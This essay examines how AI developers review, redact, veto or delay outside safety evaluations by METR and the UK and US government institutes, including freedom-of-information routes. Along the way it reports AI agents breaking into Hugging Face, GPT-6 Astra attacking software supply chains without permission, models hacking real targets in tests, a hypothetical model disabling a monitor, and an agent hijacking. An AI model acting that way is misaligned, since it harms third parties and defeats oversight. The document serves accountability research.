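### Statements about Anthropic's review

In its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, METR disclosed that Anthropic "did not make any modifications", and added in a footnote that the process had not led METR to change its conclusions, takeaways or tone. METR itself could still have altered a sentence in response to a comment, but the footnote limits how serious any such change could have been. The footnote's statement does not appear in METR's appendices on its review process in 2026.

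METR did not disclose in the pilot review whether Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Readers know that there was a mutual NDA and a publication review, but both could exist with or without a veto. METR disclosed a veto in both 2026 reviews, but the earlier agreement may not have had the same term.

In 2026, METR replaced the statement about tone with a more exact account of redactions. It reported none in the automated-research review and only the reworded objection in the Opus 4.6 review. METR also disclosed that it could say whether any redactions had happened. Readers can give more weight to "No redactions happened" because METR could have reported the opposite.

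The missing statement probably doesn't mean that Anthropic softened the reviews, since METR called the evidence in the automated-research section inadequate. Still, an account of redactions may not cover every edit. METR counts rewording a passage to reveal less as redaction, but it might not count softening a sentence because Anthropic thought it unfair. METR also describes Anthropic's editorial control as "primarily" for removing sensitive information, without saying what else it was for.

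The OpenAI notes have the opposite gap. In them, METR tells readers about its conclusions and tone but not whether it removed anything. Of the five METR reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's risk reports, only the pilot review covers both subjects.

Readers cannot check the Opus 4.6 review by comparing its two published versions, because neither is the text as it stood before the publication review. The versions differ mainly because Anthropic revised its own report.

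### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to its premises to study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), discloses more about how it was edited than METR's earlier notes on OpenAI's models did. METR and Redwood both published the report, with the same account of its terms.

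OpenAI agreed at the outset that the authors could describe the scope and terms of their work in general language, but it could redact any other non-public information. The authors negotiated with OpenAI over how to describe each redaction in the text. They also stated on the cover that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

The cover sentence is meant to warn readers if those negotiations fail. Wijk and colleagues explain that its wording indicates whether they believe OpenAI removed something important that the two sides could not agree on how to describe. The warning works only if they are free to change the wording, and it depends on their judgement of what is important. OpenAI could have removed less important details and the wording would have stayed the same.

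Many of the redactions are visible in the text. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model, and the authors note in square brackets that OpenAI removed some context about the model's training and use to protect its intellectual property. Readers can therefore see that information relevant to the agents' behavior is missing, but not how much. Elsewhere the authors replace a figure with a rough description, such as "[very large budget left]" for one agent's remaining budget. This hides the number but still shows that the agent was giving up a lot by risking its own task.

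OpenAI also restricted direct quotation of the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues had included more than 100 raw extracts in a private report to the company, but could publish only thirty. They paraphrased others in curly brackets, with angle brackets around any part whose meaning they were unsure of. In one raw extract, an agent that has found the other agents' message board exclaims "OH MY GOD!" In a paraphrase of another agent's reasoning, they write only "[Excitement]". Readers learn that this agent reacted strongly, but only through a word the researchers chose, so they can't judge the reaction for themselves.

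The redaction marks do not always show who removed the information. The authors attribute several redactions to OpenAI by name, and they say in a footnote that they themselves left out search terms that would have named other companies. But either OpenAI or the authors could have made the redaction marked "[account name redacted]". This matters little for an account name, but it would matter more if the missing words described a failure by OpenAI.

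OpenAI gave feedback on more than confidentiality, and the authors disclose that they responded with corrections and edits to "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone." Two months earlier, METR had told readers that OpenAI's review did not change the tone of METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. The different disclosure in August is some evidence that METR does not repeat the same statement regardless of what happened during the review.

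It also leaves readers with less assurance about this report. They know that the tone changed, but not where or in which direction. Feedback on tone can improve a report, for instance when a draft presents a guess as fact, but it can also make a serious failure sound routine. The bracketed marks don't help, because they show missing information rather than changes in emphasis.

Even readers who saw the drafts might not be able to tell why a passage changed. The authors visited OpenAI three times and substantially revised the report as they received more data. A passage may have become milder because new transcripts contradicted it, or because OpenAI objected to the wording. The authors could clarify this by publishing a short list of the main edits and the reason for each.

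In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues also disclose a pressure that did not depend on any request from OpenAI. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and they write that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. Comparing the drafts would not necessarily reveal these judgement calls, since the authors may have made some of them before OpenAI saw any of the text. They stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

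## The power to block or delay a report

When OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the Hugging Face incident, it reserved the right to redact non-public information from their report. METR accepted terms that gave developers more control over some of its other work in 2026. OpenAI could refuse to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic could veto METR's reviews of its risk reports. A developer with this power can block a report without identifying any non-public information in it, or delay approval until the findings no longer matter.

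### Redacting a passage and refusing consent

The difference between a right to redact and an approval right matters most when the evaluator and the developer cannot agree. In the earlier invented report, the evaluator called monitoring alone "an inadequate safeguard". To remove this judgement, a developer that may redact only confidential information has to argue that it reveals some. If the developer wins that argument, the evaluator can mark the redaction and publish everything else. A developer with an approval right can block the report without making the argument, so the evaluator may soften the sentence before the developer reads it.

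A developer with a right to redact non-public information could in principle still remove most of a report, because nearly everything an evaluator learns about an unreleased model is non-public. But if the evaluator may mark the redactions, readers at least learn that the report exists and that the developer removed most of it.

Developers can also narrow a report before anyone drafts it. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR's assignment excluded earlier episodes during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company's investigation and response. OpenAI could comment on METR's draft, but METR did not see OpenAI's own report on the incident before publication, so it could not check its draft against the company's account.

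Some of the vetoes METR describes are broader than others. The whole GPT-5.6 Sol post needed OpenAI's approval, but METR says the only conclusions OpenAI could legally have blocked were those about risk that depended on non-public information.

Even this narrower power could have removed METR's main conclusions. METR trusted none of its time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. METR based these conclusions on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. If OpenAI had blocked them, readers might have received the unreliable estimates without METR's opinion of how dangerous the model was.

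Anthropic's veto was broader, covering each of METR's 2026 reviews as a whole, including criticism based entirely on Anthropic's public text. METR had measured the time horizon of Opus 4.6 separately from its review, so it could presumably have published that estimate even if Anthropic had vetoed the review. But readers could not have replaced the review itself, because they had not seen the five redacted passages that METR had read.

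### Why an evaluator might accept a veto

METR says Anthropic had a veto because the two organisations were still piloting the review process. It wants future publication reviews to cover only redactions, with no general veto. METR stated this aim in March 2026 and repeated it in May, when Anthropic still had the veto.

METR makes a similar argument about OpenAI. It considers the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation a step forward and supports trying such arrangements "without the additional friction of a formalized oversight relationship". A company that gives outsiders an unredacted report and answers dozens of questions cannot predict everything they will write. Several sentences that are harmless individually might together reveal a training method, and removing any one of them might not be enough to prevent that. A company that can stop publication as a last resort may be willing to share more.

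A developer's right to redact a report already protects most secrets. A general veto over publication mainly adds protection against criticism that reveals nothing confidential, and the public wants external evaluators for that kind of criticism. For the rare cases where redaction isn't enough, a contract could allow a veto only if the developer explains in writing which secret redaction would fail to protect.

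Because OpenAI could have used its veto to block some conclusions, METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Readers can still learn about GPT-5.6 Sol from METR's post, but they cannot assume that METR would be able to warn them if it found a more dangerous model.

### The informal understanding

A developer could respond that its legal right matters little in practice. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI, for both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, that the review would cover secrets and not METR's conclusions about safety.

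The publicly known facts about OpenAI's edits fit this understanding. METR reports no changes to its conclusions or tone, and everything Sato listed as cut from the GPT-5 report is information a company might plausibly want to keep confidential.

METR can also resist some pressure from developers. It accepts no payment from them for its risk assessments, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. It can therefore afford to turn down an evaluation if the developer's terms are unacceptable. But it still needs access to unreleased models, which only the developers can provide.

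So far, METR does not appear to have lost this access by criticizing developers. After calling Anthropic's evidence inadequate in a May 2026 review, METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release and reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. OpenAI let a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spend three weeks testing its internal monitoring system, and METR reported publicly that they had found novel vulnerabilities. This record supports the informal understanding better than a promise would, because a developer could easily punish a critic by not inviting it back.

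The understanding is still much weaker than a contract. If an executive who respects it leaves, a successor might know only the written terms and refuse approval for any reason they permit. METR would have difficulty enforcing an unwritten agreement.

A developer could also block an alarming conclusion without breaking the understanding. Suppose a developer tells an evaluator in confidence that a model switched off a monitor on the developer's servers, and the evaluator concludes that the developer should stop using the model internally. Publishing even the conclusion alone would suggest that something had gone wrong inside the company. The developer could honestly object on grounds of confidentiality, and the public would not see the warning.

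This problem is likely to grow as evaluators study risks that are harder to see from outside. According to METR, it is "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm" whether a well-behaved future model has merely learned to evade monitoring, because evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems. Their conclusions would then depend heavily on non-public information, and OpenAI could block conclusions of that kind for GPT-5.6 Sol.

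### Why favourable findings do not test the understanding

A record of approving reports that find low risk does not show whether a developer would block a report that finds a model too dangerous to release. Suppose one developer never blocks a report, while another approves criticism of its methods but blocks every report that finds a model too dangerous to release. If evaluators sent each developer six reports that found low risk, both would approve all six. An outsider could not tell from these records which developer blocks reports, even after sixty more favourable ones.

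METR's published reviews contain little that would force a developer to choose whether to block or delay them. METR did not mark "disagree" for any of the 20 claims it rated across two reviews. In its review of the February version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, it agreed with nine of Anthropic's claims, mostly agreed with five and was uncertain about one. In the updated automated-research review, it agreed with four claims and was uncertain about one.

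METR also has a label, "critical issues", for objections serious enough to make it significantly disagree with a report's key conclusion. It did not use the label in either review.

OpenAI approved a METR post about a model that cheated unusually often, so it does not block everything embarrassing. Anthropic let METR write that Anthropic's evidence did not support its conclusion. Neither case shows what the company would do if an evaluator rejected the company's conclusion itself.

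The automated-research review came closest to such a case. METR found enough reassurance in evidence from outside the risk report. Without that evidence, METR writes, it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have classified some issues as critical if the answers had not reassured it. Anthropic would then have had to decide whether to allow a review that disagreed with its main conclusion.

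Anthropic also had less to lose from that review than from a warning about its newest model. The review covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and METR noted that it did not apply to the more recent Claude Mythos Preview. A much better test would be a report, finished before launch, in which an evaluator concluded that the company's next flagship model was too dangerous to release.

### How a veto could leave no trace

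METR describes each developer's review in the report that the developer reviewed. A developer that blocked a report would therefore also block METR's description of the review. All the accounts discussed so far come from reports that developers did not block, so they cannot show that developers never use a veto.

An evaluator may not be free to say that a developer blocked its report. The contract's terms may be confidential, and before launch the evaluator may not even be allowed to reveal that the model exists. After launch, a system card that omits the evaluation would be only weak evidence that the developer blocked the report, because some evaluators choose to report only to the developer.

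Reports also fail to appear for harmless reasons. METR lacked the capacity to evaluate GPT-5.5, and Apollo Research decided not to formally assess Opus 4.6. Someone who didn't know why either assessment was missing could easily have suspected the developer of blocking it.

Sometimes the developer may not need to refuse. An evaluator that expects a refusal might write a short private memo instead of a public report. The evaluator would then have no rejected draft to show anyone, even if it later became free to talk.

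Delay is even harder to identify. A developer can have good reasons to ask for another round of corrections, wait for a lawyer who is away, or propose publishing on launch day. But a report about whether to release a model is most useful before the release, and an evaluator cannot accuse the developer of blocking a draft that is still under review.

The 2026 reviews of Anthropic's reports give no sign of a long delay, since METR published each within two weeks of submitting it. Opus 4.6 was already public in both cases, so Anthropic could not have used a delay to release the model before the criticism appeared.

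A deadline in the contract would make it harder for the developer to delay a report. For instance, the contract could let the evaluator publish if the developer has not objected within 21 days. To stop publication, the developer would then have to refuse explicitly, which is easier for an evaluator to document than an unanswered email.

### What a missing report suggests

An invented example shows how much readers could learn from a missing report. Evaluators write 1,000 reports, 10% of them unfavourable, and developers block half of the unfavourable ones. Staff shortages and other harmless causes keep 5% of the favourable reports from being published.

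| Finding | Published | Never appears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Favourable | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Total | 905 | 95 | 1,000 |

A reader who knows that a particular report is missing can divide the 50 missing unfavourable reports by all 95 missing reports:

50 ÷ 95 ≈ 53%

For a published report, the corresponding probability is much lower:

50 ÷ 905 ≈ 5.5%

Before knowing whether a report had been published, a reader would have put the probability that it was unfavourable at 10%. Learning that it was not published raises this to about 53%, because unfavourable reports are ten times as likely to go unpublished as favourable ones.

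Only a reader who knows that the evaluation took place can make this calculation. Other readers see 905 published reports and have no reason to look for the other 95. If they use the published reports to estimate how often evaluations go badly, they will get 5.5%, a little over half the true rate.

The 53% figure depends on the invented rates. If developers blocked only one in ten unfavourable reports, the probability that a missing report was unfavourable would be about 18%. If they blocked half, but harmless problems stopped 20% of favourable reports, it would be about 22%. A missing report is therefore a reason to ask questions, but not proof of a bad result.

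Evaluators could make missing reports more informative by explaining harmless absences, even without permission to announce a veto. If they explained 40 of the 45 missing favourable reports in the table, 55 absences would remain unexplained, 50 of them for unfavourable reports. The probability that an unexplained missing report was unfavourable would rise to about 91%.

Readers also need to know how long to wait. Suppose the 905 reports that eventually appear do so at a steady rate between the fourth and twelfth weeks, whatever their findings. In week four, a missing report still has a 10% chance of being unfavourable, the same as any other report. By week eight, half of the 905 have appeared, but the chance that a missing report is unfavourable has risen only to about 14%. It reaches 53% in week twelve. If developers were slow with every report, favourable or not, readers would have to wait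 longer before drawing any conclusion.

### Public notice that a review is under way

For both 2026 reviews, Anthropic partly offset its power to block publication by letting METR say publicly, at any point in the process, that it was reviewing the report. If METR had announced its review of the sabotage report when the review began on February 11, and Anthropic had later vetoed the review's publication, readers would have known that a review was missing. Journalists could then have asked both organisations what had happened.

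METR was only permitted to disclose the review, so the remedy depends on METR announcing it. Telling readers about the review only on publication day would not help them notice a veto. METR also does not say whether it could have announced a veto or mentioned the review after the process ended. A stronger term would let the evaluator state at the start what it is reviewing and when it expects to finish, and later say so if the developer refused consent.

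The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI itself announced that METR would take part in an outside assessment of how the models had behaved in the incident. Because this promise was public, OpenAI would have been embarrassed if no report had appeared.

Advance notice can also show readers when an investigation is narrower than it could be. The investigation OpenAI announced covered only the models' behaviour, while METR's proposals, published in July 2026, called for independent researchers to investigate the causes of serious incidents as well. According to The Decoder, this would include checking whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. Researchers would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data.

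An evaluator testing an unreleased model has a harder time giving notice, because an announcement could reveal that a launch is near. The evaluator could wait until launch day to disclose that it had tested the model and intended to publish a report. By then, the announcement would reveal little of use to competitors. It would come too late to affect the release, but readers would know to expect a report.

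### The four-company pilot

Notice would also be useful when several companies take part in one assessment. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on the agreements for its pilot with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. It describes a private report for each company and a public report summarising METR's findings across all four. The firm does not say whether a company could withdraw from the pilot or block the public report.

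If a company could withdraw after reading its private report, withdrawal could be as effective as a veto. The public report might cover only companies that were comfortable with their results, and readers would not know that another had left. METR could prevent this by announcing the participants before any of them received their results.

A company would probably find it harder to block the whole public report than to withdraw quietly. Blocking the report would also delay findings about three competitors, and those companies might object or tell others what had happened. How much this protected METR depends on terms that Neal & Leroy did not disclose, including whether METR could publish the remaining findings if one company refused consent.

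## How government institutes handle developer comments

The British and American government institutes, AISI and CAISI, share findings with developers privately, but neither appears to have published a rule on whether a developer may comment on a draft report, correct it or block its publication. Unlike METR's posts on OpenAI's models, AISI's 2026 reports on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra open without a note about the developer's approval, so readers don't know whether Anthropic or OpenAI saw the text before publication.

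### Agreements known only in outline

CAISI signed its first agreements with developers in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. According to the news site MeriTalk, the memoranda give the institute access to major new models before and after release and allow joint research on risks and ways to reduce them. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

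In May 2026, CAISI reached similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that the older partnerships continued under updated memoranda. According to CIO Dive, the new terms reflect directives from CAISI and the Secretary of Commerce, as well as President Trump's AI Action Plan. These descriptions cover what the government may test and when, but not who decides what it publishes. The memoranda do not appear to be public, and the rules on publication could be in a separate nondisclosure agreement.

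AISI also depends on developers' cooperation. Ministers created it without legislation, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) calls the company's agreements with both institutes voluntary. A developer that disliked a report could therefore offer less access next time, even if it had no right to object to the text. The UK government credits AISI's "close working relationships" with AI companies for helping to fix vulnerabilities before models come into wide use, so it has a reason to protect those relationships.

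Someone asked the UK government for full copies of its current and former agreements with 14 named organisations, including two Anthropic companies. The government refused because answering would have exceeded the cost limit in the Freedom of Information Act 2000. It did not have to decide whether the agreements were confidential, so a request for the Anthropic agreements alone might get a more useful answer.

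The British government also has a broader memorandum with OpenAI, which is easy to confuse with a testing agreement. *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (UKTN, March 2026) reported that the technology department had run no trials under the memorandum. Those trials concern the government's own use of AI and are separate from AISI's safety tests.

### What developers learn before the public

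*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI published in October 2024, describes how it works with developers. AISI wants enough time to test a model, check the results and report back to the company before release. The quickest set of tests takes a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. The most thorough takes several weeks. By that timetable, the week AISI had with an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was barely enough for the quickest set.

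To save time, AISI writes much of its report before it receives the model. It designs the experiments, sets out how it will score them and drafts the kinds of claims and headline statements it expects to make. Research directors and outside advisers can criticise this draft. If a developer later objects to the scoring method and seems to want a more flattering one, AISI can answer that it chose the method before it had any results. If AISI published the early draft alongside the final report, readers could see whether an expected result was missing.

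Company staff can influence AISI's work before there is a draft to review. AISI wants regular technical discussions with them before and during testing, including about the company's own results, which AISI uses for calibration. These discussions can prevent mistakes, such as running a model with the wrong settings, but they also give the company a chance to shape AISI's expectations.

AISI also keeps some information from developers. It wants guarantees that companies will not log its prompts, and in 2024 it was still working out how much it could share without revealing its full testing method. This limits what a developer could correct even if AISI invited comments. Suppose AISI tells a company that its model answered 70% of a private set of chemistry questions correctly. The company could point out that AISI tested an outdated version of the model, but it couldn't check the marking scheme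 for errors without seeing it.

AISI also wrote that it was still working out how to tell developers about findings that might concern national security. In these cases, the government might withhold some of what it knows from the developer. With a private evaluator such as METR, by contrast, the developer can read the whole draft and the public may get a shorter version.

Developers sometimes publish an institute's findings in their own words. In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI to test the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI had early access and later attacked the released version. It found two vulnerabilities that it first thought nobody could exploit, then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent and got past OpenAI's protections about half the time. OpenAI published this account in September 2025 and chose how to describe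 the flaws and CAISI's initial misjudgement.

AISI referred readers to OpenAI's post and a similar one by Anthropic. It said this kind of work is meant to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers make their systems more secure. A private report is enough for both purposes, which helps explain why the institutes can do a lot of testing without publishing much of it.

### From colours to names

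AISI published its first technical results in May 2024 without naming the models. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) lists them as red, purple, green, blue and yellow. Readers learned that the models came from major laboratories, but not which ones or whether AISI had tested the latest versions.

According to AISI's *Our fourth progress report*, these models were already publicly available when AISI tested them in April 2024, so the need to keep an unreleased product secret doesn't explain why AISI identified them only by colour. AISI may have wanted to avoid publishing a ranking while its methods were new, or to avoid embarrassing companies whose cooperation it needed. Either way, anonymity made the results harder to use. A hospital choosing between two models could learn that some of the tested models had weak safeguards, but not which ones.

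Withholding the models' names also made the work harder to check. Tech.eu lists five colour code names, while AISI wrote five months later that it had reported on four large language models. The difference may have a simple explanation, such as a different way of counting versions, but outsiders can't tell without the names.

In late 2024 the British and American institutes began publishing joint reports on named models. AISI dates the first, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to November 19 and the second, on OpenAI's o1, to December 18. Both reports describe testing before deployment, but they came out four weeks after the upgraded Sonnet launched and about two weeks after o1 did. They could therefore inform customers, but not a public debate about whether to release the models.

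Reports that named the model tested remained uncommon for some time. MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* reports that officials confirmed an OpenAI model was among the 16. In early 2026, the business magazine Raconteur counted two detailed evaluations published by AISI and 22 anonymised models tested, though the first count depends on what qualifies as detailed. In November 2025, AISI had also published alignment findings on three named Anthropic models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and a snapshot of Opus 4.5 from before its release.

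OpenAI's published contract wording would have kept the results from the Opus 4.5 snapshot confidential. Anthropic's agreement with AISI may have no such rule, or Anthropic may have given permission to publish.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

By April 2026, AISI was publishing results within weeks of a model's announcement. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, and AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* the same month. AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It also reported that the model failed a second simulation, of industrial equipment, and that neither network had active defenders.

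AISI does not say in the post whether Anthropic read a draft, suggested corrections or had to agree to publication. It also does not mention leaving anything out, although it clearly left out the tasks behind the success rates it gives. A blog post would leave those out anyway.

The GPT-6 Astra report contains much more raw material. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) put the model in simulated hacking exercises and recorded whether it attacked software projects it had no permission to touch. They print many extracts from its raw chain of thought and note that researchers chose them by hand. They mark omissions with bracketed dots and put a star on some extracts where they added spaces for readability. An appendix shows five randomly chosen starting points for the exercises, with the instructions the model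 received.

This labelling is more careful than many evaluators provide, but it covers only the researchers' own editing. The researchers don't say in the main text whether OpenAI reviewed the report, so readers can't tell whether a bracketed omission shortened a rambling passage or removed something OpenAI considered secret. A month earlier, OpenAI had limited the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident to thirty raw extracts, so it evidently considers such material sensitive. Either it allowed AISI to quote the Astra extracts or their agreement did not require its permission.

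AISI's report includes a finding unfavourable to OpenAI. With the model's cyber safeguards switched off, Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In its system card, OpenAI described Astra as better aligned than Sol and reported roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of internal coding tasks. Both results can be correct, since the tests put the models in very different situations. The fact that AISI published its result suggests that OpenAI tolerates disagreement from a government evaluator, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI could have prevented publication.

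The abstract mentions twice that OpenAI's safeguards, which were off during the tests, should block such attacks. A company reviewing the draft would want readers to know this, but so would any fair-minded researcher, because readers could easily misread the result without it.

OpenAI first disclosed AISI's Astra tests in the system card it published when it launched the model on September 3. AISI's own report followed on September 28. Souly and colleagues explain that the results in the card came from an early version of the test, in which the model's awareness that it was in a simulation was a problem. They made the simulation more realistic before publishing their own results. The security company Socket noted in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI had described independent findings of this kind in the card but left them out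 of its launch announcement.

AISI has also published unflattering facts about itself. On August 4, 2026, it disclosed that models had acted against real people and organisations during one of its cyber tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 such actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate account, OpenAI attributed two unsanctioned actions to its model and noted that AISI had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. AISI itself had identified this as a possible cause.

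When the developer and the institute publish separate accounts, the developer can give its side without changing the institute's text. Readers can compare the two and see where they differ, whereas they usually can't tell what a developer's comments changed in a draft. Separate accounts work less well for technical secrets, because the institute has already published the secrets by the time the developer replies.

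In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI disclosed a mistake in the network's setup that gave the models a better starting position than intended. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes AISI as saying that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared in this blog". Engadget takes this to mean that the tests measured only the minimum of what the models could do, which fits AISI's remark that larger budgets or human help might improve the results. Out of context, the quote could also mean that AISI was holding back stronger results.

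### Models that anyone can download

Evaluators don't need the developer's agreement to test an open-weight model, because they can download it and run it on their own computers. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. AISI's summary names the model instead of using a pseudonym, and reports that it trails the leading closed models from the United States. In a separate comparison, AISI named two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and estimated that they performed similarly to closed models released four to seven months earlier.

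A Chinese developer has no contract that lets it demand changes to such a report, and no guaranteed chance to correct an honest mistake. If an institute ran Kimi K3 with settings that made it perform badly, Moonshot AI might be the first to notice, but only after publication. A short period for factual comments would be useful, since the company could not use it to stop the report.

American developers may have more influence over these reports than the Chinese company that built the model, because both comparisons depend on results from closed models. If an institute obtained those results through early access, its agreement with the American developer might restrict it from publishing them, even in a report about another company's model. The institute could avoid this by testing only the released versions through ordinary accounts.

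A government evaluator can be independent of the developer without being neutral. The United States regards Chinese AI companies as competitors, so a finding that their models lag behind is politically welcome. This isn't evidence that CAISI or AISI got the result wrong, but it gives readers good reason to look for the methods and test settings in these reports, just as they would look for signs of company influence in a report on an American model.

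### The government's own reasons for withholding

Government evaluators can leave out information for reasons unrelated to protecting a developer. Britain's AISI works with classified or otherwise sensitive information about possible attackers. In an account of its early work, it explains that modeling in detail how AI could cause harm often requires such information. Naming a particular group and the step it was struggling with would help readers understand why a test score matters, but could also reveal what the intelligence services know.

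Like private evaluators, AISI handles hazardous detail, such as ways to get past a model's safeguards. Souly and colleagues could print long instructions from their exercises because the networks were fictional, but it would be more dangerous to publish an exact prompt that made a released model explain how to grow a pathogen.

Even harmless test questions need to be kept private, because published questions could end up in the training data of later models, which might then score well by remembering the answers. AISI's May 2024 results came partly from more than 600 private, expert-written questions on chemistry and biology. Unlike a developer's trade secret, a private question set has to be kept from the developer as well as the public.

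AISI also restricts access within the government. It divides its staff into groups with named members and gives each person only the information they need. It uses one code name for each major AI company and another for each round of pre-release testing. These names protect commercial information during the work and are not necessarily related to the colours in the May 2024 results.

AISI sometimes publishes findings late. In February 2026 it estimated internally that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. It published the estimate in May and warned that two newer models had already exceeded the trend. Nothing in its account suggests that a developer caused the delay.

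### Freedom of information requests

In Britain, anyone can ask a public authority for information it holds, including information it left out of a published report. Outsiders can use such requests to question AISI's decisions, but not those of METR or Apollo Research, which are private organisations. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so requests about its work go to the department.

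An authority that refuses a request normally has to name an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act. Several could apply to a developer's comments on an AISI draft:

- Section 23 covers information from or about security bodies. These include GCHQ, the intelligence agency to which the National Cyber Security Centre belongs. The centre helped review the design of the simulated network AISI used for the December 2026 tests.
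- Section 24 covers other information that the government needs to withhold to safeguard national security.
- Section 36 protects the effective conduct of public affairs. A department might argue that companies would stop giving frank comments if it published them.
- Section 41 covers information that the authority received in confidence, if releasing it would be grounds for a legal claim.
- Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests, including a developer's.

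Sections 24 and 43 are "qualified" exemptions, so the authority must also weigh the public interest. In a reply about its engagement with certain companies, DSIT listed transparency and accountability as reasons to disclose information it was considering withholding on national security grounds. A developer with an approval right doesn't have to weigh the public interest.

Departments sometimes succeed in withholding information on commercial grounds. DSIT withheld some information about ministers' meetings with Amazon over an £8 billion investment, citing sections 36 and 43 among others. The Information Commissioner's Office, which handles complaints about refusals, upheld the department's use of both sections in December 2025 (ICO, 2025). AISI's exchanges with developers concern safety findings rather than an investment, so the public interest in disclosing them may be stronger.

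In July 2026, Britain's nuclear regulator released three documents about a project on regulatory experiments. It told the requester that it had withheld some information and explained its use of section 43 (ONR, 2026). The requester therefore knew that information was missing and the legal ground for withholding it, which is more than readers learn from an unmarked removal.

Requesters can take a refusal to the Commissioner and then to a tribunal, but this is slow. SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025) describes a case against the British tax authority over its use of large language models. The request dated from December 2023, and the tribunal ruled in 2025. The developer might well have replaced the model by the time a similar case about an AISI report ended.

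American law has comparable exemptions for classified information and for trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which could apply to requests for CAISI's records.

### Telling the removals apart

Suppose AISI finds that a model helped testers get past a laboratory's safety checks, and the published sentence reads, "The model succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts, using [method removed]." Readers could not tell from this sentence why the method was removed. AISI might have removed it to stop criminals from copying it or because it came from a classified source, or the developer might have asked for the removal to hide a design detail from competitors.

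The table compares three ways in which information could disappear.

| What happens | Who decides | What outsiders see | How they can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer uses an approval right | The developer, which may not need to give a reason | Often nothing, unless the evaluator may disclose it | They can only ask the developer or the evaluator |
| AISI removes something from its own report | AISI or another part of the government | Whatever AISI chooses to mark or explain | They can request the missing information from DSIT |
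| DSIT refuses a request for information | DSIT, subject to the Commissioner and the courts | Usually a reply that names an exemption | They can complain and then appeal |

Even when a department refuses a freedom of information request, it may not be clear who wanted the information withheld. Section 43 of the Freedom of Information Act protects a developer's commercial interests, but the department makes the decision. It may have acted on the developer's objection or spotted the problem itself. A company could also raise a national security concern that the government then adopts as its own. AISI could make its reports clearer by giving each redaction a two-word label with the reason and the source, such as "hazard, AISI" or "commercial, OpenAI", except where the label itself would reveal something classified.

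It could also publish its rules for developer comments without revealing anything about a model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes terms for private evaluators that would also suit a government institute: a limited time for the developer to point out factual errors, narrow rights to redact, and editorial control for the evaluator. Such terms are workable with large developers. According to the same paper, the four companies that took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report let METR publish it without their approval.

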